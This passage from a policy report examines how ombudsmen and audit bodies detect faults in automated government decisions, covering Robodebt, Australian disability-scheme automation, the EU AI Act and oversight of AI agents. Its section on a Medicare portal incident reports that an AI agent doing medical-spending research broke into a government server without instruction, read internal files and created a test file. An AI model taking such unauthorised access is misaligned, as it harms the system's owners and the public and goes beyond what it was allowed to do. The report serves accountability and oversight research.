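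The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, made some of the most detailed proposals. In its submission to the Attorney-General's Department, it asked for a public register, internal records that outside auditors could use, and a duty to tell people when an automated error had affected them. It also proposed that anyone entitled to reasons for a decision could request a technical explanation that an expert could check. A complainant could then bring an ombudsman something much closer to evidence than a letter that doesn't explain the result.

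The consultation had produced no published recommendations by late May 2026, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a later submission from the same institute. In July, three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government again promised to develop the framework, making it one of five AI safety priorities and putting the attorney-general in charge (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Neither iTnews nor Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, mentions any decision about an auditing body.

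A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Pollock explains that privacy policies must from then on describe the personal information that computer programs use and the types of decision they make, if those decisions could significantly affect someone. The Privacy Act also covers most federal agencies, so oversight bodies will get more public notices to read, but no new way to check whether the notices are true.

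The government also has a mandatory policy for its own use of AI, updated in December 2025. It requires agencies to keep an internal register and assess the impact of AI tools. But Chaney points out that it does not cover automation without AI, such as Robodebt and the aged care algorithm.

### Automating discretion in disability support

Before agreeing on general safeguards, the government asked parliament for broad new powers to automate decisions in one of its largest programmes, the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. A 2026 bill allowed the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to use computer programs for decisions involving an "evaluative determination". This covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that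 something is true.

Brennan and colleagues explain the difference with an invented benefit. If everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database qualifies, a computer can check the list as well as an official can. If the benefit is for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, someone has to judge that risk from the person's circumstances. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed a computer to make the second kind of decision.

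The government said it aimed to automate low-value, routine claims that meet clearly defined criteria. UTS (2026) quotes this description but argues that the bill's wording goes much further and would let a computer decide a person's support needs and access to funding.

The bill named certain provisions for automation and let the minister add others by regulation. If an added provision involved judgement, the minister only had to be satisfied that automating it was appropriate. The chief executive had to write an operating procedure for such decisions. Brennan and colleagues objected that parliament could not veto this procedure and that the bill did not guarantee staff a say in the final decision.

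Correcting a wrong result could also be difficult. Under the bill, only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and that power could not be delegated to staff. Existing law prevents the chief executive from reviewing their own decisions, so the submission warned that people might also lose their internal review. But the bill stated that it left other review rights intact, and the submission asked the government to clarify how the provisions fitted together.

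Two rounds of amendments added some protection. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a duty, added on 1 July, to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. That gives an ombudsman time to learn that a system exists, but hardly enough time to test it. The document also announces an independent review of the whole reform in 2029.

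The Senate's amendments of 18 August dealt with debts. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell people that they have a debt and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. Such rules would have helped Robodebt's victims. The summary lists no further change to the automation provisions.

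On 5 August, the Australian Human Rights Commission called for a halt to the NDIS reform bill, though its concerns went well beyond automation (*Human Rights Commission urges Australian Government to hit pause on NDIS reform*, 2026). Parliament passed it two weeks later, and the governor-general signed it on 20 August, according to the NDIS (2026).

The new law may make some faults harder to establish. The job seekers' cancellations were unlawful because neither an official nor the software had exercised the discretion the act provides for. If a law expressly lets a computer exercise discretion, an ombudsman can no longer object merely because no human did. The ombudsman would have to show that the program failed to weigh what the law requires, and would need the business rules and a good sample of decisions to do so. Finland responded to a similar problem by leaving case-by-case judgement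 to officials.

### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, tell the people affected, and explain the results. Humans would be able to override high-risk systems.

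The bill would also prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions, according to a summary on OPAX, a website that tracks parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would apply to automation that other laws authorise, so it could limit what the disability agency does, depending on how the exceptions work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would get review and audit functions and oversee a public register of systems.

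This would fill the gap that recommendation 17.2 identified, but only if the ombudsman had enough staff. A private member's bill in Australia cannot appropriate public money, so the government would have to fund the work. The government would also have to support the bill for it to pass, because it has a majority in the lower house. OPAX records that Chaney moved the second reading on the day she introduced the bill, and lists no vote since.

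Kate Chaney MP argues in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that governments should not wait for complaints before checking a computer's work. She also cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions. The 761 responses came from her constituency, so they are weak evidence of what Australians think generally. The faults that existing bodies found late are stronger evidence for her bill.

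### Documents and tests under the EU AI Act

Article 77 of the European Union's AI Act gives public authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, a way to obtain documents and tests, but only for AI systems. Each member state must publish a list of these authorities. Their powers cover the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

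An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the procedure in July 2026. Before that, a rights body could demand documents directly and then had to inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side. An equality body that suspects a benefits score of discrimination would now proceed as follows:

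1. It asks the market surveillance authority for the information it needs to do its job.
2. The authority supplies the material, if necessary after getting it from the developer or the agency that uses the system.
3. If the documents do not settle whether the system breaks the law, the equality body can make a reasoned request for a technical test.
4. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely.

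If the result shows that the system breaches the act, the market surveillance authority must require the operator to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. It can also demand changes to a system that complies with the act but still endangers fundamental rights.

Going through another authority could slow an investigation, especially as "reasonable time" is not a deadline, but it could also help a small equality body that has no engineers. The new text does not change existing national powers, so the Défenseur des droits can still ask a benefits fund for its files directly.

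Agencies often cannot test for discrimination between ethnic groups because they hold no data on origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) may also make these tests easier. It extends the permission to process sensitive data for detecting bias to organisations that use AI systems, where this is strictly necessary, but does not oblige every agency to carry out the tests.

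Rights bodies will often have little to request until agencies and developers have to produce the documents. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for the listed high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain systems that public authorities use.

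The act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, however much harm it does. A European version of Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside Article 77, and a rights body investigating it would have to rely on its ordinary powers.

### Whether recommendations are enough

Defenders of recommendation-only powers argue that they keep agencies cooperative, because officials who expect advice rather than a fine can admit a mistake early instead of calling a lawyer. Recommendations can also cover things a court would rarely order, such as a clearer letter or an apology. Some quick repairs fit this account. The agency running Robodebt added a helpline number to its letters two weeks after the ombudsman's staff suggested it, and the Dutch probation service corrected OxRec's swapped formulas within months of a private warning. But both repairs were easy to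 make, and neither required the agency to give up its system.

Binding orders also have drawbacks. A body that can punish has to hear the agency's defence, prove its case and survive an appeal. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration over childcare benefit more than three years after the benefits office had removed nationality from its selection model. Under Australia's constitution, only courts can conclusively decide whether someone has broken federal law, so Parliament could not give the ombudsman the power to make a final ruling that a scheme is unlawful.

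Critics reply that agencies can ignore the recommendations that matter most. Australia's health department only "noted" the proposal to let officials override the aged care algorithm. Robodebt also casts doubt on the claim that agencies are more honest with an overseer whose powers are mild, because officials withheld documents from the ombudsman even though he could not stop the scheme or fine anyone.

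Whether an ombudsman needs more than the power to recommend depends on how the agency responds to a finding. If the agency accepts that it was wrong, a recommendation may be enough and is usually faster. If it disputes the law, more cooperation will not settle the matter, and the ombudsman needs access to a body that can. Poland's commissioner could go to the Constitutional Tribunal. Australia's ombudsman could have sought a tribunal's opinion on income averaging in 2017, but did not.

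If the ombudsman had a right to take legal questions to court, agencies would have a reason to take its objections seriously, and its everyday work would stay informal. Going to court would still be slow, so parliament could add a power to suspend a disputed practice until the court rules. That power would suit debts and penalties, where the government can usually collect later if it wins, much better than aged care, where suspending the assessments could leave people waiting for help.

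## Estimating how much is detected

Stronger powers help an oversight body only with the faults it knows about. No one can calculate what share of faults that is, but the documented cases show who usually notices a fault first and how long an official finding takes. Simple calculations also show which faults are likely to go unnoticed.

### Twelve cases compared

The table covers twelve cases, from five countries, whose published records show what went wrong and how it became known. The start is the date of the first wrongful decision or the date the faulty system came into use. The finding is a standing body's first official objection to the practice.

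| Case | Start | Who pointed out the fault first | Standing body's finding | Halt | People affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garnishee orders, New South Wales | January 2016 | Ombudsman's staff | November 2021 | None; changed in 2019 and 2022 | Unknown; over 1.6 million orders in 2018–19 | Discovered |
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | Department's lawyers (2014), then a tribunal member (2017) | None on legality | Late 2019 | Almost 400,000 | Missed |
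| Families using one childminding agency, Netherlands | July 2014 | A lawyer (2016), then the Council of State (2017) | August 2017 | Agreed by August 2017 | About 232 families | Confirmed |
| Nationality in childcare benefit files, Netherlands | January 2014 | Journalists | July 2020 | October 2018 to February 2019 | Records on about 1.4 million | Confirmed |
| Checks on student grants, Netherlands | 2012 | Journalists | November 2024 | June 2023 | More than 10,000 | Confirmed |
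| Welfare fraud model, Rotterdam | 2017 | City's audit office | April 2021 | 2021 | About 30,000 scored | Discovered |
| OxRec reoffending tool, Netherlands | April 2018 | Justice inspectorate | February 2026 | February 2026 | Over 43,500 uses a year | Discovered |
| Job seekers' cancelled payments, Australia | April 2022 | Department's outside lawyers | August 2025 | July 2024 | 964 | Confirmed |
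| Aged care assessments, Australia | November 2025 | Assessors, families and politicians | October 2026 | None | Unknown | Confirmed |
| Automated tax decisions, Finland | Unknown | Ombudsman and a parliamentary committee | November 2019 | None; new law in May 2023 | Unknown | Discovered |
| Profiles of unemployed people, Poland | May 2014 | Campaigners | 2016 | 2019 | Everyone registered as unemployed | Confirmed |
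| Family benefits score, France | About 2011 | Researchers, journalists and campaigners | None public | None | 32.3 million in scored households | Pending |

Standing bodies discovered four of the twelve faults and confirmed six. Two of the four discoveries are debatable. Rotterdam's auditors warned of a risk of bias that journalists later measured, and the Finnish committee was raising the same objection as the ombudsman.

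The table includes only faults that somebody noticed. Counting the faults that everyone missed would lower the share that standing bodies discovered, so four in twelve overstates their detection rate.

Scandals, which leave long public records, are also more likely to appear in the table than faults that an ombudsman settles informally. Oversight bodies may therefore discover more than a third of the faults that come to light. Nine of the twelve cases are Australian or Dutch, partly because national scandals in both countries led to inquiries that published internal documents. Other countries may have just as many faults but fewer published documents about them.

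### How long detection took

The job seekers' case has the most precise timeline. The law changed in April 2022. The employment department's outside lawyers raised the problem about 17 months later, and the department paused the cancellations about 27 months after the change. It formally told the ombudsman five months after the pause, and he reported about 40 months after the law changed.

The ombudsman could not have shortened the period in which people lost money, because the department stopped the cancellations before it told him about them. The department could have shortened it by acting sooner on the lawyers' warning. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, roughly 350 of them took place between that warning and the pause.

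The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have told his office in July 2024. He opened his investigation two months after he was told and widened it in June 2025, according to his *Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). If he had been told five months earlier and had worked at the same pace, he would have reported in about March 2025, still eight months after the pause.

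Nine of the twelve cases have both a known start and a finding, and the median time between the two is about four years. The finding took about one year for aged care, roughly two for the Polish profiles, just over three for the childminding families, slightly longer for the job seekers and about four for Rotterdam's model. It took nearly six years for the garnishee orders, six and a half for the nationality records, nearly eight for OxRec and about 12 for the student grants. The median is probably too low for faults in general, because the French score has been in use for some 15 years without a public finding, and faults that nobody has noticed can't be included without an end date.

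Slow investigations explain only part of this. In the student grants case, about 11 of the 12 years had passed before journalists reported the pattern, and the data protection authority then took 17 months. For the childminding families, the lawyer's complaint came about halfway through. The aged care finding came quickly because assessors saw the results of many cases and could tell at once when they disagreed with one. In the other cases, hardly anyone outside the agencies could do the same.

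In four of the six confirmed cases, the agency had stopped the practice or agreed to stop it before the standing body published its finding. Those findings still mattered for compensation and for proving that the practice had been unlawful or unfair, but they came too late to protect anyone from it.

### Why complaints miss faults

Suppose that each of *n* affected people complains to an oversight body with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the body receives at least one complaint is

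1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the 964 job seekers and a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance of receiving at least one complaint is about 62 per cent. But an investigator who reads a single letter about a cancelled payment will probably see it as a dispute over one person's excuse. It might take three similar letters to suggest a problem with the system, and the chance of receiving three or more is only 7 per cent.

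| Chance that an affected person complains | Expected complaints from 964 people | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 62% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99% | 86% |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Small changes in people's willingness to complain therefore make a great difference to the chance of detecting a fault, and so does the number of people affected. If each affected person has a 0.1 per cent chance of complaining, a fault has to reach about 3,000 people before a body can be 95 per cent sure of receiving at least one complaint.

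Two of the Australian cases suggest that 0.1 per cent is a reasonable order of magnitude. The 241 early complaints to the ombudsman about Robodebt equal about 0.19 per cent of the 126,571 people who had received debt notices in 2016, although the periods do not match exactly and newspapers were already covering the debts. For aged care, Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 170 requests for review in 2024–25, before assessors lost the power to override the tool. There were more than 200,000 assessments that year, so fewer than one in a thousand led to a request. Most of those assessments may have been right, so the rate among people with a wrong result was presumably higher.

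The formula's weakest assumption is that people complain independently of one another. They complain in clusters once a newspaper describes their problem or a lawyer with one client finds out about the others, as happened with the Dutch childminding families. Clusters make a pattern easier to see, but they usually form after someone outside the oversight body has noticed the fault.

Relevant complaints are also mixed in with many others. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the employment department, Services Australia and a national helpline received 11,652 complaints about employment services between July 2022 and July 2024. Most were about the service people got from their employment providers, so a handful of complaints about cancelled payments would have been easy to overlook.

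### How many people complain or appeal

Surveys suggest that people complain much more often than one time in a thousand. In a survey that Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) commissioned in 2016, 36 per cent of people who had been unhappy with a public service said they had complained. In a later survey, PHSO's *Complaining about the NHS during the coronavirus pandemic*, the figure was 30 per cent, though only about 150 people answered that question. The charity Citizens Advice estimated that 4.2 million of the 19.2 million people in England who had a poor experience with a public service over two years, or 22 per cent, complained formally (*Fifteen million people’s problems with public service go unreported*).

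The French figure is higher still. The Défenseur des droits' *Relations des usagers avec les services publics* (2025) surveyed 5,030 people in mainland France by telephone. Of those who had had a problem with a public service in the previous five years, 88 per cent had contacted the agency again, though this is only a first step. About half of those who did not go back to the agency looked for help elsewhere, most often from family and friends, and only a minority turned to an association, an advice centre or the Défenseur.

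Formal legal steps are rarer. Hoekstra, Ljujić and colleagues (2026), in *Geschilbeslechtingsdelta burgers 2024*, surveyed 6,760 people in the Netherlands about problems that could have a legal solution. Of those with such a problem, 41 per cent contacted the other side themselves and 27 per cent got legal help. Only 3 per cent took a legal step on their own, such as filing an objection, and 13 per cent did none of these things and sought no other professional help. The total share who object is higher than 3 per cent because lawyers also file objections for their clients. Only 8 per cent of the problems involved a public body, so the figures mostly describe disputes with shops, employers and neighbours. But people were less likely to act when the problem was discrimination, defamation or bad treatment by the government.

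The surveys and the much lower Australian rates are compatible, because several things have to happen before an oversight body hears of a fault. Suppose half of the people affected notice something wrong and 30 per cent of those complain to the agency. Suppose also that one in 20 of those who complain goes on to the ombudsman, and one in ten of their letters contains the detail that would reveal the fault. The chance that any one affected person alerts the ombudsman to the fault is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.075 per cent. The 30 per cent resembles a survey result, but the other numbers are invented. The last step is probably difficult in practice, though, since only 11 per cent of the Dutch respondents thought of their problem as a legal one.

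People often stay silent because they think nothing will change. In the Dutch survey, 42 per cent of those who took no action thought nothing could be done. The same share of the French respondents who had not gone back to the agency said doing so would be pointless. In Citizens Advice's *Learning from mistakes*, 52 per cent of people who had not complained felt that complaining "wouldn't change anything".

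Vulnerable people have further reasons not to complain. Citizens Advice found that younger people, older people and those on low incomes tend to find formal complaints hardest. Some people fear that complaining will affect their access to services, according to PHSO's *How we're using research to address barriers to complaining*. In the French survey, half of those who had experienced discrimination by a public service had given up claiming something they were entitled to, compared with 20 per cent of other people. The Défenseur des droits (2026) said at a press conference in June that vulnerability weakens people's ability to act and leads them to give up their rights.

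The evidence is mixed. The French survey also found that people who struggle with paperwork contact the agency again about as often as everyone else, probably because they depend on the money. Dutch people who qualified for subsidised legal aid were slightly more likely than others to get legal help. A large loss can lead even quite reluctant people to object, as the 390 objections from the Dutch childminding families show. But Hoekstra and colleagues warn that their survey under-represents people who read poorly, have few digital skills or speak little Dutch. These people are also the most likely to be missing from complaint files.

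Agencies influence the rate too. In its standard cancellation letter, Services Australia said only that the person had no reasonable excuse, and put the right to a review in small print at the end. The ombudsman's staff watched recordings of four investigations of missed tasks, and in one, the officer imposed a penalty without mentioning that right.

### What six failures in nine audits can tell

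Audits don't depend on anyone complaining, so they could in principle provide an estimate for the whole government. The Dutch national audit office failed six of the nine algorithms it examined in 2022, or 67 per cent. With so few cases, that percentage is very uncertain.

If the nine audited algorithms are treated as a random sample, the six failures give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 30 to 93 per cent for the share of all government algorithms that would fail the audit. If the true share were 30 per cent, a random sample of nine would include six or more failures only about once in 40 draws, and if it were 93 per cent, six or fewer would be about as rare. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the auditors would have needed a random sample of about 85 algorithms.

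Even the wide interval is valid only for a random sample, and the Netherlands Court of Audit chose high-risk systems, which probably raised the failure rate. Excluding systems no longer in use may have lowered it somewhat. A system failed if its safeguards were inadequate, whether or not it had made a wrong decision. Six failures out of nine is good evidence that weak safeguards were common among the government's riskier algorithms, but it can't be used to estimate how many people were wronged.

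### Overturn rates as a warning sign

Agencies already produce a measure that is easier to obtain, the overturn rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Some of the most alarming rates concern Australia's employment providers. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51 per cent of the 3,820 job seekers it assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it investigated 18,170 reports that a job seeker close to losing money had failed a task, and rejected 27 per cent of them. In its own desk checks, the employment department removed almost one in five of the failures it examined.

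These figures are more informative than most because Services Australia routinely reviews everyone who reaches a certain stage, so the results do not depend on who has the confidence to appeal. But not every overturned decision was a provider's mistake. A medical condition explained 21 per cent of the rejected reports and confusion about the task another 21 per cent, and the provider may not have known about either. In 7 per cent of the rejected reports, there had been no failure.

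The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish how the department used these overturn rates. From July 2022 to July 2024, the department put one provider on a performance improvement plan and issued 11 warning notices, although its contractors ran 1,486 sites.

The same checks also show that an overturn rate cannot reveal faults in a step that nobody reviews. The checks continued throughout the 27 months in which the cancellations were unlawful, but the reviewers were looking at excuses, and the fault was in the next step, the automatic cancellation.

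A low overturn rate can be even more misleading. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10,000 of them wrong. If 1 per cent of the people wronged appeal and all of them win, reviewers will change 100 decisions. The agency can then truthfully report that only 0.1 per cent of its decisions were overturned, although 10 per cent were wrong. The same caution applies to the Polish job centre profiles, which clerks rarely changed and unemployed people could not appeal.

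Reviewers may also make the same mistake as the agency. Dutch parents who left a small share of their childcare costs unpaid could be told to repay their entire childcare benefit. Until October 2019, the Council of State would have ruled against parents who appealed against having to repay all of it, and those rulings would have made the benefits office look more reliable.

It therefore helps to look at the number of appeals along with their results. Liao reports 989 requests for review of aged care assessments between November 2025 and early June 2026, or about 140 a month, ten times the monthly average of the year before. Publicity probably encouraged some of them, but reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, which suggests that it did not mainly attract hopeless cases. People may have withdrawn some of the weaker requests before a ruling. Even so, a tenfold rise and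 a high overturn rate should prompt an ombudsman to examine the system, not just individual files.

To use this signal, an oversight body needs to know how many decisions an agency made, how many people challenged them, and why reviewers changed the ones they did. The employment department could not say how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged. A regular review of randomly chosen decisions would supply much of the missing information, provided the reviewers also checked the law and the software's instructions.

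### Faults that oversight may prevent

These counts leave out any faults that oversight bodies prevent, which defenders could argue is their most useful work. An official who expects an auditor or ombudsman to look into a new program may consult a lawyer before launching it and so avoid a fault. Such prevention would not raise the share of existing faults that oversight bodies detect, but it would make the bodies more valuable than the twelve cases suggest.

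Deterrence is hard to measure, but it can be done. A government could introduce audits at some agencies a year or two before others, then have independent experts test randomly chosen systems in both groups. Suppose they found faults in 20 of 100 systems at agencies without audits and in 10 of 100 at agencies with them. The test used earlier to compare selection rates would give a z of 1.98, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96, so a study of 200 systems could barely detect even a halving in the number of faulty systems. Agencies' files could provide other evidence, such as a memo recommending that officials drop or change a plan because the ombudsman would object.

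None of the twelve cases includes such a comparison, and the little evidence they contain is mixed. Revenue NSW changed its garnishee system while the ombudsman was asking questions, but the system was already faulty, so this shows influence rather than prevention. The French farmers' fund removed nationality from its algorithm because of concerns about discrimination, but it may have feared the courts more than the Défenseur. Services Australia told the ombudsman that it had reviewed its automation after the unlawful cancellations were discovered and would keep checking its older systems. Publishing how many faults those reviews found and corrected before anyone complained would provide real evidence of prevention.

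The job seekers' case also suggests that the effect can be weak. The ombudsman had urged agencies in several earlier reports and submissions to correct systemic errors quickly, and was concerned by "a continuation of the same sort of issues". The department's outside lawyers spotted the problem two months after the Royal Commission published its report on Robodebt, and the publicity may have made them more alert. Yet the department, which delayed its own digital safeguards because of that report, went on cancelling payments for almost ten more months.

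## Overseeing AI agents in government

The software in the twelve cases mostly produced a score, a debt or a decision and then stopped. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps itself, using other software. It could read a claimant's letter, look up her address, correct her file and write back to her. Oversight bodies typically took about four years to make a finding about the simpler software, and they have little experience with agents.

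### What governments let agents do

Governments have been quicker to announce AI agents than to publish figures about them. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration said it was giving all its staff access to agents for multi-step tasks, such as reviewing products before they reach the market. These agents are in live use, though staff can choose whether to use them. In January 2026 Britain's technology department chose the AI company Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant would start by guiding job seekers. Neither announcement described an agent that decides who gets a benefit.

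National inventories of government AI don't show the scale either, because they count systems, not how much each one does. One entry could be an agent that drafts ten letters a week or one that changes ten thousand records a day. Laws are also a poor guide to actual use. Australia's new disability support law lets a computer program exercise discretion, but that does not mean an agent is doing so.

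Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, see enormous potential for agents in government because much of its work is repetitive and well documented. They add that the ideal use of agents depends on fully digital services, while many agencies still combine old computer systems with manual steps.

### The Medicare portal incident

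In June 2026 an AI agent that did not work for the Australian government got into its records. OpenAI was running the agent on a model it had not released to the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website where Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it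 had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the breach itself, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and agency staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

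In *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, White describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of an agent accessing a government website without human instruction. It does not belong with the twelve earlier cases, because it was not an automated decision and nobody lost a payment. But it shows that an accurate description of an agent's purpose, such as a register entry that said "researches medical spending", can give no hint of the danger.

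### The proposed AI safety regulator

On 10 November 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. According to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it would enforce standards on every company that wants to operate in Australia with frontier AI (the most advanced models). Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. There would be fines, but the government has not said how large. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

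The announcement followed a rapid review that the prime minister's department conducted with Services Australia and several security and AI bodies. The review's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, information-sharing, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing law and the security of government networks. They treated government agencies as possible victims of AI agents, and did not cover how agencies should control their own AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. One recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory incident reporting. The government had earlier accepted two Robodebt recommendations with the same wording and passed no law to carry them out, though Albanese has publicly promised legislation this time.

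As announced, the regulator would mostly not cover the government's own agents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes duties that fall on AI developers, and a benefits agency that builds an agent on a commercial model would be a developer's customer. The developer would have to report the model's misbehaviour, which could help the agency, but many faults would not count as misbehaviour. If the agency's instructions misstated the law and the agent followed them, the model would have done what its developer intended, even though every decision was unlawful. The cancellations of job seekers' payments involved a fault of this kind.

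The government has left its own software to a separate framework for automated decisions, which Fraser (2026) lists among the government's July safety priorities. The 2027 bill could still bring agencies under the regulator, but the announced duties don't require it.

### From one decision to many actions

A Robodebt investigator could start with a debt and check the one calculation that produced it. But an AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone makes a formal decision, and the fault can be in any of them.

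In this invented example, a woman who receives housing benefit writes that she has moved in with Anna, her sister. An agent reads the letter, checks the population register and updates the woman's file, but it records Anna as her partner. The benefits software then applies the rule for couples and cuts the payment. An investigator who compares the decision with the law will find no error, because the software applied the right rule for the information in the file. Another agency's software may meanwhile have copied the false entry.

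The next person who writes such a letter may get a different result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can change what an agent does later. The agent might ask the second person who Anna is instead of assuming. Rerunning the first case once therefore proves little. If the agent makes the mistake in one run out of 20, a single rerun has a 95 per cent chance of not showing it. An investigator would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

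The model may also be unavailable by the time someone complains. The inspectors used OxRec's version history to date its errors to 2018. But a commercial model usually runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace it within months. If the agency has no copy, an investigator can test only the replacement, which may not make the same mistake.

Suppliers may also hold the records. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could examine its own server, but OpenAI had the record of what the agent had been trying to do. An ombudsman can usually demand an agency's files, but access to a foreign company's files depends on national law and the agency's contract. The agency should therefore settle the ombudsman's access before it buys the agent.

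An official's signature does not remove these problems. Huq argues that British officials who rely heavily on AI should have to inquire into the system's reliability as well as the facts of the case. He bases this on a 1976 ruling against a minister who had overruled a local council's school plans. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time but had not checked whether it could do so without the teachers' help. Later judges added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information.

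On this reasoning, an official who lets an agent recommend discretionary decisions would need evidence that it handles such cases well. But a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought the official's inquiries sufficient, so one favourable test report might be enough.

### What an investigator would need

The older cases suggest five things that an oversight body needs, and each becomes more demanding with agents.

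| Need | Older case | What agents would require |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of systems | California, where state bodies reported no high-risk systems | A list of agents and their permissions |
| Records in bulk | Dutch checks on student grants | A record of every action, with the data the agent saw |
| The ability to rerun a decision | OxRec | The stored model version, its instructions and the file as it was |
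| Early notice of known faults | Job seekers' cancelled payments | A duty to report incidents to the oversight body |
| Power to halt | Aged care assessments | A way to withdraw permissions, and staff who can take over |

An agent's permissions matter more than its name or purpose because they determine which databases it can read, which records it can change, and what it can do without approval. An agent that only reads files becomes much riskier once someone lets it edit them, but its register entry may stay the same. Agencies may struggle to keep a list of permissions. In the Dutch audit of nine algorithms, six organisations did not know which of their own staff had access.

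Action records should come from the databases the agent uses as well as from the agent itself. If the agent's own log omits a change to a file, the database's log will still show it. Schmitz and colleagues warn against assuming that monitoring tools can see the whole process, because parts of it may run through older systems or on paper. Agencies also have to keep the records long enough, since a log deleted after three months is useless to an ombudsman who receives the complaint after two years. But complete logs would contain a lot of personal data, so agencies would need strict limits on who can search them.

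In October 2026, the European Ombudsman addressed a simpler version of this problem when it asked the European Commission for better records of how the experts who assess funding bids use AI. Without a record from the expert or the Commission, a bidder who suspects that a chatbot wrote an assessment can't prove it, and an ombudsman can't tell whether the expert used the chatbot to correct a sentence or to choose the score. A log of the Commission's own software would miss a tool that an expert opened on a personal account.

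Storing a model version is easiest if the agency runs a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. With other models, the agency could require the supplier to keep each version for a fixed period and rerun cases on request. The investigator also needs the woman's file and the agent's instructions as they were on the day of the decision, because someone may have corrected the file or changed the instructions since.

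Bot Mutiny quotes the Medicare review's recommendation that the government explore support for reporting near misses, such as protections for people who disclose them. These reports could reveal a fault before it harms anyone. But protections that restrict how authorities use a report could keep it from the ombudsman, so the law should say that the ombudsman may see it. In the job seekers' case, the department told the ombudsman five months after pausing the cancellations, and an AI agent could take a great many actions in that time.

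An agent can be simpler to halt than an older program, because the agency may be able to withdraw the agent's permission to change files and let it keep drafting letters. This only works if enough staff remain to make the changes themselves. Halting the agent doesn't reverse its earlier changes, so the agency needs records of the agent's actions to find and restore the files it altered.

### Drawing a sample of actions

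No ombudsman could read every action of a busy agent. A random sample can reveal common faults, and the necessary size follows from a short calculation. If a fault occurs in a share *r* of all actions, the chance that *n* randomly drawn actions contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, that number must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ r

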